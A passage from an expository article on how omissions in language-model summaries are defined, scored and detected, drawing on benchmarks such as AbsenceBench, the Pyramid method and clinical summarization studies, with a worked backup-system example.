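# Detecting omissions in model-written summaries

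## What counts as an omission in a summary

An omission is content from the source text that should be in the summary but is missing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize conversations, news stories, patient records and technical reports for people who often will not read the original. An omission can mislead these readers even when every sentence in the summary is true.

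Calling a missing sentence an omission means judging that it should have been in the summary, because every summary leaves out much of its source. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as a reduction of a source text, by selection or generalization, to what is important in it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used five collections of medical and scientific texts. The source had 1.6 times as many sentences as the summary in the radiology reports, and 12.9 times as many in the biomedical articles. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) took 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes and looked for each one in the clinician's written account of the stay. About 6% appeared there directly, just over 30% supported something in the account while adding detail to it, and the remaining 64% had no counterpart. A language model sorted the sentences, and it agreed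 only moderately with the two clinicians who labeled a sample.

A small invented case shows what is at stake. A company's technicians try out a new backup system, which copies the company's files every night so that staff can restore them after a loss. They write a report for the manager who will decide whether to buy it. The report contains eight facts:

1. The test lasted 30 days.
2. All nightly backups ran.
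3. Four of five trial restores worked.
4. The failed restore lost two days of billing records.
5. The vendor promises a fix but gives no date.
6. The system costs a third less than the old one.
7. Staff found it easy to use.
8. The team met on Tuesdays.

A language model condenses this to: "In a 30-day test, all nightly backups ran. The system costs a third less than the old one, and staff found it easy to use." The summary covers facts 1, 2, 6 and 7 correctly. A manager who reads only this will probably buy the system, because nothing in it suggests that restoring files, the purpose of a backup, failed one time in five.

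Journalists have long known about the same problem. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines "context bias" as leaving out facts that a reasonable reader would need, "even if everything stated is technically true". One of its examples is an article that reports a 20% rise in a city's spending on administration without mentioning that the city had reclassified the budget category. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that misleading omissions in news previews usually change the story's slant rather than its topic, most often because background is missing.

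### Salient and not covered

Four facts are missing from the backup summary, but only three of them are omissions. Nobody needs the team's meeting day in order to decide on a purchase. A missing fact counts when it is salient, meaning that it belongs in a summary written for this purpose, and when the summary does not cover it in any wording. Bedi and colleagues write the two conditions as a set. Each sentence *u* of the source gets an importance label, 1 if a good summary should retain it and 0 if not, and a coverage label, 1 if the summary represents it and 0 if not. The omissions are then

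O = { *u* in the source : importance(*u*) = 1 and coverage(*u*) = 0 }.

For the manager, the salient facts are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} and the covered ones are {1, 2, 6, 7}, so O = {3, 4, 5}. The summary covers four of the seven salient facts, a share that researchers call completeness. O can contain only facts from the source. If the technicians never tried restoring a database, a summary that does not mention databases has omitted nothing, and the test is at fault. This definition is narrower than the journalist's sense of missing context, which also includes facts the reporter never gathered.

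An older definition relies on a human-written reference summary to decide what is important. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) treat as an omission whatever the reference contains and the model's summary lacks. They match each summary to the lines of dialogue it draws on, which gives a set G for the reference and a set C for the model's summary, and start with the lines that are in G but not in C. A program can do this without judging importance, but one writer's choices become the standard, and Sparck Jones had already warned that a human summary is not necessarily the best one to measure against. The method also needs a reference, which isn't available when a model summarizes a new document. For hospital discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information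 as an omission only if it both appears in the reference text and is necessary for safe and effective care.

The importance label depends on who is reading and why, however researchers set it. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp, and held that the situation, the audience and the intended use decide what a summary should contain. Some summaries are partial by design, such as one that gives only the plot of a novel. An accountant comparing prices needs fact 6 from the backup report and little else. Fact 8 matters most to a colleague booking meeting rooms, so the summary that misled the manager also fails this colleague, but over a different fact.

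Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, put part of this into a formula. Let *d* be the weight of a piece of information in the source and *k* its weight in what the reader already knows. Its importance is then proportional to

*d*^α / *k*^β,

where α and β set how much each side counts. Information scores high if it is prominent in the source and new to the reader. A reader's question enters through *k*: whatever bears on the question gets a low value, as if the reader knew nothing about it. Suppose that the eight facts of the backup report have equal weight in the source, that α and β are both 1, and that *k* is 0.05 for the lost billing records and 0.25 for the Tuesday meetings. The billing records come out five times as important. The formula does not supply those values of *k*, though, and in this case they do all the work.

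Importance is a matter of degree in this model, so someone had to choose a cut-off to produce the 1s and 0s in the set above. Peyrard also points out that when many pieces of information have similar scores, many different summaries are equally good. In that case, the absence of any one piece is a weak reason to criticize a summary. In practice, experts disagree about which omissions matter. Two clinicians reviewed the 250 candidate omissions that Lin and colleagues' system had ranked highest. At least one of them confirmed 141 as clinically meaningful, but both confirmed only 71. Neither had treated the patients, which may explain some of the disagreement.

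### Compression, false statements and partial loss

A summary can properly leave out content that fails the salience condition, but a reviewer can find it hard to tell this apart from a real loss. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), seven resident physicians rated model-written summaries of 31 phone calls about heart attack patients. They listed laboratory results, history and examination findings that they wanted but did not find, and also praised the summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need. Thoroughness got one of the two lowest average scores, 4.4 out of 5, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected lost information or intended brevity.

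One way to avoid this difficulty is to use a stricter rule. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes of medical consultations and checked only whether each note included the facts established in the conversation. They acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave out some of those facts. Their rule is easier to apply consistently than a test of whether the note is good enough for its reader, but it measures something somewhat different.

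Added or altered content, usually called hallucination, is the opposite kind of error, in which the summary states something the source does not support. In a summary of the backup report, "The vendor will deliver the fix in March" would be an addition and "all trial restores worked" an alteration. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that graded the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate". The correct grade is also missing, but a physician who checks "severe" against the record will find the mistake, so it makes sense to class it as an alteration. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which covers discharge summaries for newborns in intensive care, treats unsupported assertions, contradictions and omissions as separate categories.

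A summary can lose part of a fact, keeping the main point but dropping a number, a condition or a qualifier. In a dialogue used by Zou and colleagues, Karen plans to ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice, and the model's summary says she is calling "her friend" without mentioning the friend's profession. In a case from *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), a summary records that a patient is trying to keep to a low-sodium diet but leaves out which foods she has given up. The detection method studied in that paper marked the whole fact as missing, and the paper leaves open how to measure degrees of loss. The system from Lin and colleagues makes the opposite error. It has a middle label for sentences whose content the summary reflects without the value, timing or method, but it reports only sentences with no coverage, so it can fail to flag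 a dropped dose when the summary reflects the rest of the sentence.

Fox and colleagues grade the loss of a fact by how much of it remains in the note. Of the 293 pairs of notes in their main test of omissions, 150 remove a fact completely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 keep a full second mention elsewhere in the note, for instance in the doctor's conclusions after the finding has been removed from the examination section. If coverage means that the fact appears anywhere, in any wording, those 57 are closer to misplaced facts than to omissions, though a doctor who reads only the examination section will still miss them.

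Losing part of a statement can also alter its content. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions that had become broader. A claim about a specific share of patients can lose its number and become a claim about patients in general. A past-tense result about one sample can shift to the present tense and seem to hold everywhere. In the backup report, "four of five trial restores worked" might shrink to "trial restores worked", and then to "the system restores files". Each step only removes or loosens words, but the technicians never made the final claim. It is also hard to call that claim simply true or false, because a general statement like this leaves open how many exceptions it allows. The point at which the omission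 became an alteration is partly a matter of convention.

### How to score a detector

A detector is anything that checks summaries for omissions, whether a person, a program or a language model acting as judge. Its recall, or detection rate, is the share of real problems that it flags. If 20 out of 100 summaries contain an omission and the detector flags 15 of those 20, its recall is 75%. Researchers may also count individual omissions. A detector that flags facts 3 and 4 of the backup report as missing, but not fact 5, has found two of the three omissions.

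Recall means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything reaches 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that the detector flags. If it flags 8 of 80 sound summaries, that rate is 10%. One model judge tested by Fox and colleagues flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the notes without one. False alarms cause more trouble when omissions are rare. With 75% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, a reviewer of 100 summaries, 20 of them flawed, gets 23 flags, of which 15 are right. If the same 20 flawed summaries are among 1,000, the reviewer gets 113 flags, of which 98 are wrong.

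Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold for flagging a summary. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores separate summaries with omissions from those without, across all thresholds. The term is common in medical testing, where *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn sick person gets a higher value than a randomly drawn healthy one. In omission detection, the summaries with omissions correspond to the sick people. Suppose three summaries with omissions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four without score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The summary with an omission scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing would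 give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

Fox and colleagues also report a paired score, which looks similar but is easier to do well on. The judge rates a note with a missing fact and the same note with the fact intact. The score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower rating, with ties counting as half. Random rating would again score 0.5. In real use, nobody has the intact version, so a good paired score shows what a judge might be capable of, but not that it can identify a flawed note without that comparison.

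### Nothing to look up

Omissions are harder to check than false claims because they leave no words to look up in the source. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes this difference in legal drafting, where a lawyer can search a database for a fabricated citation but can find an omitted controlling precedent only by redoing the research. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about model-written answer keys, where a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still lack a decision, quantity or condition that the meaning depends on, and Fox and colleagues found that model judges performed near chance on omissions. The manager with the backup summary can check "all nightly backups ran", the price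 and the staff's opinion against the report, and come away reassured. Williams's claim that only redoing the work will help is perhaps a little strong, since a manager who knows backup systems would ask about restores unprompted, but even that manager would have no particular reason to ask about two days of billing records.

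## Why missing content is harder to find than a false statement

An omission leaves nothing to look up, so a reviewer has to think of the missing fact before checking for it. Chen and colleagues worked out the implications for answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that language models now write for marking tests and training other models.

Suppose a reviewer is checking the answer key for a question that asks for words meaning "very large". The key lists "huge", "giant" and "tiny", and the reviewer can always tell whether a given word belongs. They will find the false entry, "tiny", by reading the list. The key also omits "enormous", but reading the list won't reveal that. The reviewer has to think of the word themselves, which is the same task the key's author did incompletely.

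Suppose there are two possible sets of right answers that agree about every entry in an answer key. They differ only in that the second set contains one more word, which the key lacks. Every entry gets the same verdict under either set, so a reviewer who never thinks of the extra word can't tell whether the key is complete. This is true of any reviewer, human or machine, who can test only some of the possible words. A knowledgeable reviewer may still notice an omission, but can't be sure there are no others. A reviewer who knew how many right answers exist could tell that something was missing, but not what.

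The reviewer of a summary has one advantage, because the source contains every fact the summary could have left out. The manager from the backup example could get the technicians' report and check whether each of its eight facts appears in the summary. To do so, the manager would have to read the report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, and decide whether each missing fact belonged in the summary. This takes a minute for eight facts, but for the notes from a long hospital stay it is most of the work of writing the summary.

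Repeated review doesn't solve the problem if reviewers mainly strike things out, because each round removes some wrong entries from the answer key but doesn't add the missing ones. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system they ran that wrote school test questions. Among the fill-in questions that failed, an automated grader attributed the failure to missing answers 316 times and to wrong answers 33 times. But the grader was unreliable. When it marked the same failed questions again, it repeated its verdict only 25% of the time. The roughly ten-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much more common missing answers were, though its direction fits the argument.

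### Planted errors

In a controlled test, Chen and colleagues took 240 word meanings from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, and showed models three versions of each answer key: one complete, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words removed. The models had to list which words to remove and which to add. Two models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but supplied only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

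Reluctance to add words does not explain the difference, because these models suggested about 1.1 additions per key even when the key was complete. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, found 37.5% of the missing words but also suggested about 5.5 unneeded additions per complete key. Similarly, all three models removed between one and two correct words from the average complete key, so some of their success at catching planted errors came from removing many words.

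To correct for this, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the same kind of task and subtracted its false alarms. They also used an easier set of questions, in which the model saw fifteen ordinary words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word fitting the rule. Any word missing from the key appeared a few lines above it. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of planted wrong words and 64% of planted omissions, but it also removed something from 64% of the correct keys and added something to 54% of them. After subtraction, the scores are 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones, and the margin of error on the second includes zero. On the WordNet questions, the corrected scores were 0.20 for wrong words and −0.27 for missing ones.

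The subtraction probably makes 0.09 an underestimate of what GPT-5.1 can do, because a model that adds a wrong word to a complete key would not necessarily have guessed the right word in an incomplete one. But the same is true of the score for wrong words, and that score stayed well above zero.

The evidence from worked solutions to maths problems is more mixed. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from some solutions, inserted an invented fact into others, and asked four models whether the answer followed. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones. The three smaller models seldom flagged either change, and flagged the two about equally often. All four accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a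 deleted step. Accepting some of these was reasonable, because the models were asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer the missing step. All four models are also small by 2026 standards.

In one case from Madiraju's other experiments, models detect missing information quite well. When a word problem gives no prices and the question is "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", a model typically replies that it cannot tell. If the question instead includes the detail that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplies and answers $42, although the problem itself contains no such price. Across four models, 67% to 92% of answers pointed out the gap when the added detail was useless, and 47% to 84% did so when it supplied a number. In this case, the gap was easier to detect than the unsupported fact. Madiraju acknowledges that using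 the number can be a fair reading of the question, since people often ask others to assume something.

In the answer keys, a question about dollars can't be calculated without a price, but most omissions in summaries don't stop the reader this way. The backup summary reads as a complete account of a successful test, and the manager can read it and make a decision without needing the number of failed restores.

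### Judging and listing

A model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to supply. To measure this, Chen and colleagues gave models fifteen words and a rule and set them two tasks. In one, the model listed every word that fitted the rule. In the other, it judged the words one at a time, answering yes or no. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the named items that are right:

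F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the backup example, a detector that reports all eight facts as missing has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 3/8, so its F1 is about 0.55.

Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.77 at judging and between 0.26 and 0.48 at listing. Larger models did better at both, but the gap remained at least 0.25. With lists of numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", judging was nearly perfect, but listing scores were only 0.66 to 0.79.

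A model that writes a list produces one item after another and has to decide when to stop, without going back to the candidates it skipped. This format accounts for part of the gap between listing and judging. When the 14-billion-parameter model had to mark every word as in or out instead of writing a list, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still below the 0.76 for judging. Not all of the errors were omissions, since the smallest model often listed words that were not among the fifteen candidates. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model without the usual training to follow instructions listed 8.5 words on average where about five were right, and scored no better, so a learned habit of giving short answers does not explain the low scores.

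Three of the Qwen2.5 models could express the rule correctly as code. They scored 0.98 or higher when they wrote it as a short computer program and the researchers ran that program on the words. In a separate test, a model answered ten times and then judged its combined answers. The ten answers together contained at most 55% of the right items, and judging them gave no consistent improvement over a single attempt.

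All these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let two stronger models reason at a low effort setting, the gap between judging and listing nearly disappeared. GPT-5.1's listing score on the word rules rose from 0.67 to 0.98, leaving a gap of 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96, leaving a gap of 0.04. A model that reasons first can apply the rule to each word in turn, which turns listing into a series of judgments.

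Reasoning works when a short rule settles which items belong. It was less reliable when the models wrote test suites, sets of automatic checks that decide whether a program is correct. A suite that rejects a correct program is like an answer key with a right answer missing, but it usually does so because the model required a result that wasn't in the instructions. Reasoning cut the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not improve GPT-5.1's results. The researchers did not test reasoning on the WordNet synonyms, where no rule exists. That limits what the results show about summaries, because choosing the facts a manager needs is more like choosing synonyms than finding double letters. A model with time to reason can go through a source fact by fact, but it still needs a way to decide which of the absent facts mattered.

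### What an incomplete key costs in training

Omissions in an answer key can also affect a model that learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on the key, a correct answer missing from the key gets no reward.

Chen and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write answer keys for 2,400 WordNet questions, each asking for one word with a given meaning. The keys contained about half of the words that WordNet accepts, and nine out of ten keys were missing at least one. The researchers then trained two copies of a smaller model, one rewarded using these keys and the other using WordNet's full lists. Before training, 57% of the smaller model's answers matched WordNet. After training, 73% matched with the model-written keys and 91% with the full lists. The difference averaged 18.5 percentage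 points over six pairs of runs.

This result doesn't measure the effect of omissions alone. WordNet omits some real synonyms, and using it as both the better reward and the final test favors the copy trained on it. The model-written keys also included many wrong words. About 12% of the correct answers from the copy trained on those keys went unrewarded, while about 18% of the rewarded answers were wrong according to WordNet.

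To avoid relying on an incomplete standard, a second experiment asked for whole numbers that satisfy a rule, so the right answers were known exactly. The model-written keys were much better here, with 93% of the right numbers and few wrong ones. Training on them gave 95.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for the exact keys. The exact keys did better in all six pairs of runs, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. The overall loss of 1.9 points is small, and it is a more trustworthy estimate than the first experiment's. The developer would not see the loss during training in either experiment, because the incomplete key also decides which answers count as correct, and the model improves when scored against that key.

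### Missing lines with the original alongside

Someone has to decide what belongs in a summary or an answer key. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) avoided that difficulty by giving models a document, followed by a copy with some lines deleted, and asking for exactly the missing lines. Every missing line counted as an omission, and a simple program could find them all by comparing the two versions.

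The benchmark has 4,302 such pairs in three domains. The first has poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, which the model checks as if a student had recited them from memory. The second has sequences of numbers, some rising or falling in regular steps and some in random order. The third has pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes shown line by line, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and in the code they removed only lines that the programmer had added or deleted.

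Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the fourteen models, with an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. GPT-4o reached 42.0. On code, no model scored above 40.0. Models did worse on longer poems and on documents with fewer deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a long missing passage once it has found the start, but must find scattered single lines one by one. Models that reasoned before answering produced, on average, nearly three times as much text as the document. The researchers suspect that these models were rewriting the original to find the gaps.

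For comparison, three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted at a similar rate:

| Task (F1 out of 100) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted lines in poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Inserted lines in poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Deleted lines in code | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Inserted lines in code | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

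The gap is very large, but the comparison was not quite fair. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the instructions told the models to expect lines about Harry Potter characters. A model could pick these out of a poem or code by their subject, without comparing the two versions. Inserting lines in the style of the same poem would have been a better test and would probably have narrowed the gap.

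Newer results beat the best of these scores in all three domains, though only narrowly on code. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild the benchmark and run it with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences and 44.7 on code. On code it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it named about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than four were missing, so only 29% of the lines it named were right. The code score fell to 23.4 with a more general instruction that did not tell the model to concentrate on changed lines.

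How the test was run also mattered. Claude 4 Sonnet's combined score was 71 in a first attempt, when it stopped following its instructions on some long inputs, and 96 after the researchers split up the work and added checks on the output. The leaderboard on the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) lists only the original models, so it has no scores for the models of late 2026, which presumably do at least as well. Finding a literally deleted line in a poem is no longer a good example of something language models cannot do. With code, the remaining problem was false alarms, as it was when GPT-5.1 reviewed answer keys.

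### Attention and placeholders

Fu and colleagues explain the original low scores by the way most language models process text. These models, called transformers, break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that describes what it offers, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. When the model processes a token, it forms a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens it can see. In the standard form, the weight of token *j* is

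*w*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, *d* is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all the visible tokens. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. This mechanism is called attention.

An inserted line has keys that a query for something out of place can match. When a line is deleted, its keys remain only in the original, where nothing marks the line as different from its neighbors. To find the deletion, the model has to search the copy for the line's counterpart and detect that nothing there matches it. Attention is poorly suited to this because its weights always add up to 1, so the model gets a mixture of values back even when nothing matches well.

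To test the explanation, the researchers put a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets, wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores also raised scores, but by less.

These gains are consistent with the attention explanation but don't prove it. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52.1 with every gap marked, so much of its difficulty had other causes, perhaps matching up the two versions or copying out the right lines. Claude 4 Sonnet almost certainly works by attention too, and it scored near-perfectly on poems, so the mechanism makes the task harder but not impossible.

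Placeholders cannot help a real reviewer, because somebody would first have to put them in the right places. Fox and colleagues, writing about model judges of clinical notes, observe that knowing where the gap is would already be the answer. A line deleted from a poem leaves a gap between two particular lines, but the failed restore could have been mentioned almost anywhere in the backup summary, perhaps in half a sentence. Most of what a summary leaves out should also be left out, so a program that marked every absence would flag the Tuesday meetings along with the lost billing records. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only literal deletions, with the original supplied, and that a model could solve it and still handle other omissions badly. The closest substitute for placeholders is a list, drawn up from the source beforehand, of what the summary should contain. A reviewer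 can look up each item in the summary like any other claim, but will not catch the omission of anything that is missing from the list.

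## Deciding what the summary should have contained

Someone has to write a list of expected content before a reviewer can check a summary against it. Researchers have built such lists from human summaries, from a model's reading of the source, from the likely consequences of losing a fact, and from records of what past writers kept. Each method needs a way to decide which facts are important, and most of them have trouble with this step.

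### One reference summary

The list of what a summary should have contained takes the least work to make when a person has already written a summary that can serve as the list. In 2003 the Document Understanding Conference, which compared summarization systems on shared sets of news articles, scored summaries this way. One person read the articles and wrote a 100-word reference summary. Software split the reference into clauses, and a judge estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of each clause's meaning appeared in the summary being tested. The score was the average over all clauses, so every clause counted equally.

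*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) showed how much these scores depended on who had written the reference. Some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1 out of 1, while some machine summaries scored 0.5. Three human summaries of a set of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, mostly because the writers had chosen different facts. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites older research which found that even the same person selects different sentences from the same text on different occasions.

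Comparing a model's summary with a single reference misses any omission that the reference's writer also made, and it penalizes the model for leaving out facts that the writer included on a whim. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a way to reduce the second problem. Senior physicians read the human-written summary of a hospital stay and pick three facts that any good summary should include, such as a new critical diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Because they pick from the human summary, they are unlikely to add anything its writer forgot.

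### Counting the writers

The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, collects several human summaries of the same source and weights each fact by the number of writers who included it. In one of their examples, four people summarized articles about the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused or indicted, so that fact has a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. A person decides which phrases express the same fact, even if their wording differs. The name comes from the shape of the result, with a few facts at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one writer included.

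Suppose that four colleagues each summarize the technicians' report on the backup system, and each point's weight is the number of summaries that include it. All four give the result of the trial restores, so it has a weight of 4. The lost billing records and the price each appear in three summaries. The completed nightly backups and the undated fix each appear in two. The length of the test and the claim that the system was easy to use each appear in one. Nobody mentions the Tuesday meetings.

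A summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts:

score = Σ *i* · *D*ᵢ / Max,

where *D*ᵢ is the number of facts in the summary that exactly *i* writers included. The model's summary gave the length of the test, the completed backups, the price and the ease of use, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. The best four facts add up to 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so the score is 7/12, or about 0.58.

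This version of the score can miss omissions. A summary that said only "four of five trial restores worked" would get a perfect 4/4, because it contains the best single fact. Nenkova and colleagues later added a version that sets Max according to the average number of facts in the human summaries. The four colleagues included 16 facts between them, an average of four each, so the one-line summary would get 4/12, or 0.33. When the 2005 conference tried both versions, the second also distinguished better between systems.

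To find out how many writers are enough, Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of articles. They scored pairs of summaries against pyramids of different sizes and treated the result from a nine-writer pyramid as correct. With one writer, the comparison was wrong 35% of the time, and in 8% of cases where one summary was better, the worse one scored higher. With four writers, the total error fell to 14% and no such reversals occurred, and with five the error was 10%. They recommended using four or five writers, but they had tested only three sets of news articles and 100-word summaries.

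The Philippine Airlines articles show that a small pyramid can give important facts too little weight. One human summary scored 0.76 against three other people's summaries but 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts, including that the airline had sought help from Cathay Pacific and that the president had brokered an end to a strike. The larger group considered these four facts important, but they had fairly low weights in the three-writer pyramid. The summary that had received 0.10 under the single-reference method scored 0.63 against nine writers, the highest of the four summaries.

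Four or five people can't summarize every document a model will summarize, so the method is limited to testing systems in advance. The list of facts also keeps growing as more people write summaries. Four summaries contained about 34 to 40 distinct facts, and ten contained about 60. A more basic weakness is that the weights measure how many people included a fact rather than how important it is. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes equally capable writers. If only one of the four colleagues understood what losing two days of billing records would mean, the loss would get a weight of 1, the same as the ease of use.

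### Lists drawn up by a model

Language models can now list the facts in a source in seconds. *FineSurE* (2024), a method for scoring summaries, still treats people as best suited to writing the list, because they know the priorities in a field such as medicine or sales. It uses a model to write the list when no human list exists. In many recent projects, a model drafts the list and people check part of it.

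In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of key facts from 1,800 conversations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted candidate facts, then reviewed the list and rejected 4,759 of them. Four of the researchers, in two groups, judged the rejected facts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They restored 1,659 facts that both groups considered key, and the final list had 27,631 facts.

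The researchers' review improved the list, since they overruled the model on about a third of its rejections. But the other 25,972 facts, 94% of the total, went onto the list without human review. The researchers also had no step for adding facts the model had never proposed. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in answer keys, where reviewers judge the entries in front of them and rarely supply missing ones. The researchers saw the model's reasons for each rejection, which may have swayed some of their decisions.

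A model's list also varies from one attempt to the next. *SAUCE* (2026) asks GPT-4o five separate times for the most important facts in a conversation and pools the answers. It limits the number of facts because the model, when asked for everything, often listed more than 100 from a ten-minute recording, which is too long to be much of a guide to what a summary should contain.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, narrowed the list by subject. They studied human summaries in each field and drew up five to seven categories of content that kept recurring. For news, these include background, official statements and counterarguments. A model then extracted facts and discarded any that fitted no category, and a vote among three models removed more. Two expert examiners preferred the resulting lists to those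 from an earlier benchmark 75% of the time. The categories for medical research papers cover findings, diseases, experiments, treatment and prevention. A study's funding or conflicts of interest would fit none of these well, so a summary could probably omit them without losing points.

Another approach is to keep a long list and separate the main points from the details. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract 20 to 100 facts per document before it saw any summary, and tag each as a main point or a supporting detail. One of their scores is

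(main points kept / all main points) × (1 − details kept / all details).

Suppose the model tags the completed backups, the restore results, the lost billing records and the price as main points, and the other four facts as details. The backup summary keeps two main points and two details, so it scores 2/4 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.25. The second factor is meant to discourage clutter, but it can also penalize a summary for including an important fact. If the model tagged the lost billing records as a detail, mentioning them would lower the summary's score. GPT-4.1 also judged the summaries in this study, so people were not regularly involved in deciding what mattered.

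### Experts and models disagree about importance

A model's list of what a summary should contain would be less worrying if experts agreed on what is important and models followed their view. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested both points on four kinds of text. Eighteen experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer certain questions, such as what the main treatment in a trial was. Their agreement was measured as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, 0.26 for surveys of earlier research in computational linguistics, and 0.16 for discussions of results in astrophysics. The experts seem to agree more where a field has settled conventions about what a summary contains.

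To measure what models treat as important, the researchers had 13 of them summarize the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The facts a model keeps in its shortest summaries are those it ranks highest. Each model's choices varied very little from run to run but correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, at 0.35 or less. When the researchers had some of the models rate the questions directly, the highest correlation with the experts was 0.53. The models' ratings also differed from the importance implied by their own summaries. Three physicians gave the statistical results of a medical trial the top rating of 5, and the models rated them 4, but the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5.

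These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experts rated general questions rather than facts in a particular document. Still, the last result is mildly encouraging for using models as checkers, because a model can identify important information that it tends to leave out when writing. The low agreement among experts is harder to fix, since even a better model cannot match all the astrophysicists if they disagree. Specifying the reader's question or writing a severity rubric can reduce the disagreement, but somebody still has to choose the question and the rubric's criteria.

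### Weighting a fact by its consequences

Evaluators can judge a fact's importance less subjectively by asking what would go wrong if the summary omitted it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to the part of a medical note that records what the patient reports. Doctors use that part to work out possible diagnoses, so a fact matters if omitting it would change those diagnoses.

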